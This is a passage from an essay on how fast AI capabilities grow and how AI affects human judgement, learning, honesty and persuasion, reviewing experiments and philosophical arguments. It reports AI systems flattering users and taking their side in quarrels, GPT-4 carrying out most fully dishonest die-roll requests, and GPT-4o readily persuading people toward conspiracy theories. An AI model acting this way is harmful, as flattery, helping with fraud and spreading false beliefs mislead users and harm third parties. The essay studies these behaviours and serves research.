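A common measure of the pace, from the research organisation METR, is the length of task that an AI system can complete in half of its attempts, counted in the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In May 2026, METR put it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR estimated that the figure had doubled about every three months since 2024, while later estimates by others are nearer four. If it doubled every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in the three years a government might easily take to draft, pass and apply a law.

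That last figure is an extrapolation, and METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. In March 2026 it corrected an error in its method that had made some recent figures up to 20% too high. Most of the tasks involve software and have a clear right answer, unlike much of people's work. The figures also assume a success rate of only 50%, and a system that fails that often may be of little use to a hospital.

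Past extrapolations also give reason for caution. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams noticed how regularly coal output doubled, and predicted in 1909 that progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The inventor Ray Kurzweil responds to this kind of failure by arguing that although each technology eventually levels off, another then takes over, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. Even if he is right, a government can't use his argument to predict when the present methods will level off or how long the next ones will take to arrive.

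Institutions also have to keep up with how people use AI, but that use may change more slowly than AI's capabilities. American factories didn't run mainly on electricity until about forty years after the first power stations opened, because owners had to rebuild them to get the benefit. Governments can also sometimes act fast. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol to cut the chemicals responsible. Only a few companies made those chemicals, and they expected to find substitutes. Few companies make the most advanced AI either, but governments may see AI as a way to dominate the world, which none thought refrigerants could help them do.

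*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will have time to understand a slow problem, and better AI to help them with it. This is reasonable for lost jobs or a falling share of income, which officials can measure from year to year, but it doesn't help with an attack that is over within hours. Governments can keep up better by passing laws that don't need revising for each new model, such as a rule that a company must pay for the damage its systems cause. Detailed technical standards are much more likely to be out of date when they take effect.

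### Would cleverer machines have better goals?

Many optimists hope that AI will help people choose better ends as well as reach them faster. The main argument against this is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. A system could be brilliant at chemistry and use it to cure people or to poison them. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made a similar argument about humans, that people can use reason to work out how to get what they want but not what to want. Pinker relies on the same idea to argue that an intelligent machine need not want to dominate anyone, though the idea gives equally little reason to think that the machine will be kind.

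The thesis is about what is possible, not what is likely. Engineers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about right and wrong, and then train them further to behave well. Such a system may be more likely to have decent goals than one picked at random from all possible minds. If so, that would be because of what people wrote and how they trained the system, not because it is intelligent.

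The opposite hope is that good reasoning leads to good ends. Someone who thinks clearly may notice that their own pain isn't worse than a stranger's just because it is theirs, and a cleverer thinker may notice this sooner. Amodei's belief that simple ideas about fairness build on each other is a version of this hope. But a person can accept the argument about strangers and still not act on it, for example by spending spare money on a holiday rather than on helping them.

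In the essay series *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill asks what would happen after people had avoided extinction and become rich. He argues that the best achievable future is a narrow target, because a single serious moral mistake could waste most of its value. Suppose a society's value is the product of its scores on ten questions, such as how it treats animals and how it shares power. A society that gets nine perfectly right and scores 10% on the last would have only 10% of the value it could have had.

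In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider whether people would hit such a target anyway. They compare humanity to a ship looking for a small, distant island, which it could still reach if its navigation were good and the crew wanted to go there. They also point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers were trying to achieve flight.

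Aeroplanes are only a partly encouraging example. Engineers agreed on what they wanted, and crashes exposed bad designs, but a society can prosper for centuries with a mistaken view of animals. Rich countries became more tolerant of minorities in the same decades that they moved most of their hens and pigs into factory farms, so safety and comfort did not push their values in one direction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether moral views would converge widely, whether they would converge on the right answer, and whether people would then care enough to act. Since these may not all happen, they put more hope in partial agreement combined with trade. For example, if a tenth of the population cared deeply about hens and everyone else cared only slightly about the price of eggs, the tenth could pay farmers to remove the cages without changing anyone else's mind. However, people can exploit trade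 with threats. A farmer who hears that campaigners will pay him to remove cages has a reason to build more first.

AI could make this kind of trade easier by finding bargains and checking that people keep them. It could also help the farmer work out how much he can extort. An adviser that makes everyone better at getting what they want doesn't favour people who want good things.

The essays set a very high standard, a future nearly as good as possible. An optimist only has to show that the future will be better than the present. A world with no poverty or cancer would be a huge improvement even if it fell far short of the best. But the essays count strongly against the idea that moral improvement is automatic. Moorhouse and MacAskill think few likely futures would achieve most of the good that is possible unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to find out what is best and bring it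 about.

### Can people delegate virtue?

The philosopher Shannon Vallor doubts that even a machine that always gave good moral advice would be morally superior to us. Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, conscience or self-reflection could become "superhuman" merely by solving problems faster. She thinks the word leads people to undervalue what they do themselves. AI has become far more capable since she wrote, but greater speed would not answer her objection.

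Her argument suggests that nobody can delegate virtue. A man who gets a machine to write a moving apology to his wife doesn't become sorry by doing so. Aristotle thought people become brave or honest by doing brave and honest things, much as builders learn by building. A person who lets a machine make every hard decision gets no practice. Providentialists would agree, since the growth they want has to happen in people.

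A good reply is that the people we affect mostly care about what we do. A patient is better off with a doctor who follows sound advice grudgingly than with a warm-hearted one who gives the wrong drug. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* goes further and argues that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since humans are often selfish and closed-minded.

This reply works best where people can check the results, as they can in much of medicine. It works less well for questions about what is worth having, because people need some judgement to tell a wise adviser from a flattering one, and they are likely to lose that judgement if they stop using it. Experiments can test whether real advisers strengthen or weaken their users' judgement.

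### Forceps and seat belts

Even a wise and safe machine might benefit only its owners. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) gives the example of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. The forceps could save mothers and babies in difficult births, but the family kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. Other doctors began to use forceps only after a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, showed his own version in public in 1723.

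Volvo did the opposite with its seat belt and let every other carmaker use the patent for free. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Both inventions worked, but the seat belt improved welfare much sooner because Volvo decided to give the design away.

They conclude that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who did nothing to develop them, and that inventors and governments should therefore design and distribute these technologies for that purpose. They offer five arguments and admit that none is enough alone. The argument from human rights, for instance, strongly supports sending medicines to people who will die without them, but it gets weaker as needs are met and doesn't establish who has to pay. They leave open how to deliver the benefits while still rewarding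 inventors.

People might also want more than a claim to material benefit. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish that claim from a right to a say in how a technology is governed, which they think people probably have too. In the milder future that Kulveit and colleagues fear, everyone could receive a generous share of what AI produces but have no influence over it.

Their suggestions for spreading the benefits of AI include publishing research and releasing models openly. Sharing the design was plainly right for the seat belt, because it couldn't help anyone cause mass harm. If an AI model could show anyone how to make a dangerous virus, releasing it openly would be like publishing the design of Bostrom's easy bomb. A government could give people cheap access to such a model while restricting its dangerous capabilities, but the company or agency that controlled those capabilities would then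 have a great deal of power over everyone else.

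## What experiments show AI does to judgement and conduct

If people lose their judgement when they stop using it, those who solve problems with AI should do worse once the AI is gone. Optimists would expect them to do better, because AI can give everyone a patient teacher at very little cost. Researchers can find out who is right by giving AI to a random group and then testing everyone without it.

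### Learning with AI and working without it

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared three ways of practising maths among nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. One group used a chatbot much like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A second used a version with safeguards, which drew on advice from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

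In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues report that the unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. But in a later exam without AI, students who had used the unrestricted chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had no chatbot, seemingly because they had used it as a crutch. The guarded version largely prevented this loss. However, *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), a paper on a campus AI tutor, warns that preventing a loss is not the same as producing a gain. Students with the guarded version showed no sign of having learned more than those with textbooks, so their practice scores were a poor guide to what they could do alone. The trial took place in one country and covered only maths, about 15% of the year's material.

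Adults can show a similar loss within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) paid Americans to solve problems with fractions and let some of them consult OpenAI's GPT-5. The AI had the solution to each problem in advance, so participants could simply ask for it. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI users got 57% of these right, compared with 74% for the others.

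This first comparison was unfair to the AI users. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the earlier problems, but people who were bad at fractions could meet that requirement by copying from the AI. In a second experiment with 667 people, they gave everyone a short test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71% for AI users against 77% for the others. AI users had also skipped more problems in the first experiment, which looked like a loss of persistence. In the second, they skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

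In the second experiment, 61% of the AI users said they had mostly asked for answers. This group got only 65% right afterwards, while those who had asked for hints got 76%, almost the same as people who had not used AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference, although both groups had done about equally well on the first test. Nobody earned more for correct answers, so some participants may have done worse because they were annoyed at losing the AI, not because they had become less able to do fractions.

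Designers can influence how often people ask AI for help. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for more help when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Its suggestions include making people try first or giving them part of a hint.

Beginners at work may have the same trouble as students. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of such risks, describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with AI understood the code less well and were worse at finding errors in it than those without it, and they didn't save a significant amount of time. The trial was small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

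Other trials found that AI helped people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it in a supervised room, with or without ordinary AI. The students given AI did better on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them.

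This AI had no special safeguards, so safeguards can't be the whole explanation. The results may depend on which work the AI takes over. Students learn fractions by doing them, and they lose that practice when an AI does them instead. The essay writers who used AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up, which may be a better way to learn facts about a new topic.

The largest favourable trial involved 7,200 students. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), Li, Bray and colleagues asked university teachers to design AI tools for their own courses. Some built coaches that answered a question with another question, and others had students interview simulated managers or customers. A lottery decided which classes got their tools at once and which waited a term. Li and colleagues then compared each class's results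 in exams taken without AI to those of earlier students on the same course.

Students in the AI classes gained 0.32 standard deviations relative to the classes that waited. That would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile, with a margin of error from the 52nd to the 72nd. Two of the researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, had also worked on the Turkish trial. Most of the courses were in applied science and mathematics, and the tools differed too much for anyone to say which ones worked.

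The result is difficult for an optimist to rely on because so much besides AI went into it. The teachers had technical support, shared ideas with each other, and kept adjusting the tools when students complained. A teacher who spends a term rethinking a course might teach it better even without AI, and the trial can't separate that effect from the effect of AI. It is good evidence for conditional optimism. Giving students in Turkey an ordinary chatbot and no guidance came closer to testing whether improvement is automatic, and those students learned less.

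Even experienced professionals may lose skill when they work with AI. In 2025 researchers reported that after hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this finding. Only 19 doctors took part, the patients before and after were different, and the number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. The study also didn't choose at random which doctors would be exposed to AI. It therefore doesn't establish that AI makes doctors worse, but it gives hospitals good reason to run a randomised trial.

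### Advice that takes your side

A chatbot can make someone's judgement worse without doing their work for them. People act on what it tells them. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

Much of the advice AI systems give is too favourable to the user. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 leading systems for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. The systems approved of what users had done 49% more often than people did. Some of the cases came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the systems still took the poster's side about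 half the time.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people in the United States discuss a real quarrel from their past with either a flattering AI or a franker one. Afterwards, the flattered group felt about 25% more in the right than the other group and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Yet they thought the AI's advice was better and trusted it more.

In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, telling people that the advice came from a human made no significant difference to these effects. A flattering friend would presumably do the same harm, but friends flatter less and aren't always available. Cheng and colleagues compared two kinds of AI, so their results don't show that asking an AI is worse than asking nobody. A frank AI might even persuade people to apologise. They also measured what people said they would do, and someone who is half a point less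 willing to make amends on a seven-point scale may still do so.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about their personal lives. By the end, people with a flattering AI were slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with others, and their humility about their own opinions did not change.

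Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 more people and got a result that is hard to reconcile with the quarrel experiments. A single conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less. Perhaps flattery makes people think better of themselves without making them think worse of anyone else. The effect may also depend on the kind of quarrel, so it is too early to say that flattering chatbots make people selfish.

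Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI without labels. Asked to choose one to continue with, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt understood and found it easy to talk to. This illustrates Danaher's point that markets select what is profitable. A company could easily make its AI franker, but it might lose customers to a competitor that didn't. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial in which an AI designed to act as a companion cheered people up briefly but did not improve their lasting wellbeing.

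### Cheating through a machine

People can also use AI to do something they would be ashamed to do themselves. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which people roll a die in private, report the number, and earn one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, an honest person earns 35 cents on average, and someone who always reports a six earns 60.

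In the first experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a machine report them. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Honesty fell to about 75% when people had to write explicit rules for the machine, such as "if I roll a two, report a two", and to about half when they chose examples for it to learn from. When they turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% chose complete honesty.

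Köbis and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as cheats, and that a vague instruction spares them this. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to tell the machine to lie. This resembles Anders's worry that dividing up work stops people from seeing what they are doing, though these participants probably understood well enough what they were doing. The stakes were tiny, and no other player lost money when someone cheated, so the percentages may be quite different for a tax return or an insurance claim.

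The results also depended on how participants gave their instructions. When they wrote them in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for any cheating, and they asked people to cheat about as often as they asked machines. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93% of the fully dishonest requests, while human helpers carried out 42%, even though they were paid to obey. In a game about declaring income for tax, the figures were 61% and 26%.

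Many people instructed to misreport a die roll reported the true number, even when this left them worse off. Their refusal is a very small example of what would be lost under the government Kulveit and colleagues fear, whose automated police never refuse an order. A ban can make a machine refuse too. The most effective ban was a sentence after the user's instructions that flatly prohibited misreporting the die, and a general reminder about fairness was less effective. But a company can't write a separate ban for every possible fraud. The models in these tests are now old, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

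### Persuading people of true and false things

Two trials from 2024 gave optimists reason to hope that AI would improve public debate. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk to GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 answered their particular arguments with evidence. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. In the other trial, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups of British people write down their opinions on divisive political questions. An AI then drafted a statement that the whole group might accept. Participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's 56% of the time, and the groups became less divided.

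Both systems did what their designers wanted. Tessler and colleagues trained theirs to write statements people would endorse, which helps a group agree but doesn't ensure that what it agrees on is true. An AI that can persuade people to give up a false belief might also be able to persuade them to adopt one.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could change belief in conspiracy theories among 3,996 Americans. Participants named a theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. In the first experiment, where the AI had almost no safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. An ordinary version of the same model, GPT-4o, promoted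 the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

The truth had some advantages. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people moved 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than at the start. And when Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief by only 4.6 points when arguing for the theories, but still lowered it by 11 when arguing against them. So one line of instructions can make an AI much less dangerous, though a propagandist would leave it out. A later model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

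*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, gives the clearest evidence of how good AI has become at persuasion. Across four experiments, 6,923 people had nearly 19,000 text conversations with AI systems or human persuaders. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the political issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

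The AI seems to have been more persuasive because it wrote more. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the two were equally persuasive. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for the restricted AI.

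True claims did not seem to work much better than false ones. People who had heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up, and their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly correlated with false claims as with true ones. These are correlations, because nobody varied accuracy at random. A rule of accuracy did weaken the case for conspiracy theories, but about nine in ten of those theories were false, so an honest advocate had little to say. Most political arguments have plenty of true claims on both sides, and an AI that never lies could still choose the ones that suit whoever is paying for it.

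In the last experiment, the AI made people behave better, at least by most people's standards. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither group was detectably more generous when asked again. The AI could presumably also persuade people to give to a fake charity.

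A much smaller experiment, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), found that chatbots can also shift moral opinions. Its 53 participants became stricter or more lenient about particular acts, depending on the direction of the chatbot's arguments, and did not notice the persuasion. The shifts were larger two weeks later, which is surprising because the effects of persuasion usually fade. With so few participants, other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. If they find the same effect, its direction will still depend on who instructs the chatbot, as the effect of German radio depended on who controlled the transmitters.

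### Habits, customs and stronger systems

If character comes from practice, as Aristotle thought, a 15-minute trial can hardly change it. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders had disappeared. But many people talk to AI every day, so small effects might build up over years, or people might learn to discount what it tells them, as they do with advertisements. Ibrahim and colleagues' trial lasted three weeks, which is still a short time to form a habit, let alone a character. Over that time, people came to feel slightly better understood by the AI, but no more certain of their own views.

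A trial that compares two groups of individuals in the same society also can't detect a change that affects both groups. A man's wife may be touched by an apology that an AI wrote for him, but if everyone knows that machines write most apologies, a written apology may stop meaning much, and people may have to find another way to show they are sorry. Jensen and Oster could compare whole villages with and without cable television, but there may soon be few communities without AI.

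*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that the studies able to identify AI's effect on skill are small and tied to particular settings, while the large datasets on how people use AI don't record whether they learned anything. Li and colleagues' trial was large, but it took place in a university course that ended with a supervised exam. That setting is unusual, since most people who ask a chatbot about a contract or a rash are never tested on what they learned.

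Much stronger systems could change the results in either direction. A better AI tutor might detect that a student is copying and stop giving answers. A better AI persuader might also learn what persuades each listener, whereas the AI that beat the debaters seems to have relied mainly on speed. Tests that take the AI away may also become less useful, because they measure what people can do alone, and few people mind that calculators have made them worse at long division. Losing a skill matters more when someone needs it to check the AI's work, as a doctor does before acting on its diagnosis. To find out whether doctors can still do that, researchers would need to leave the AI on, insert some errors into its diagnoses, and count how many the doctors catch.
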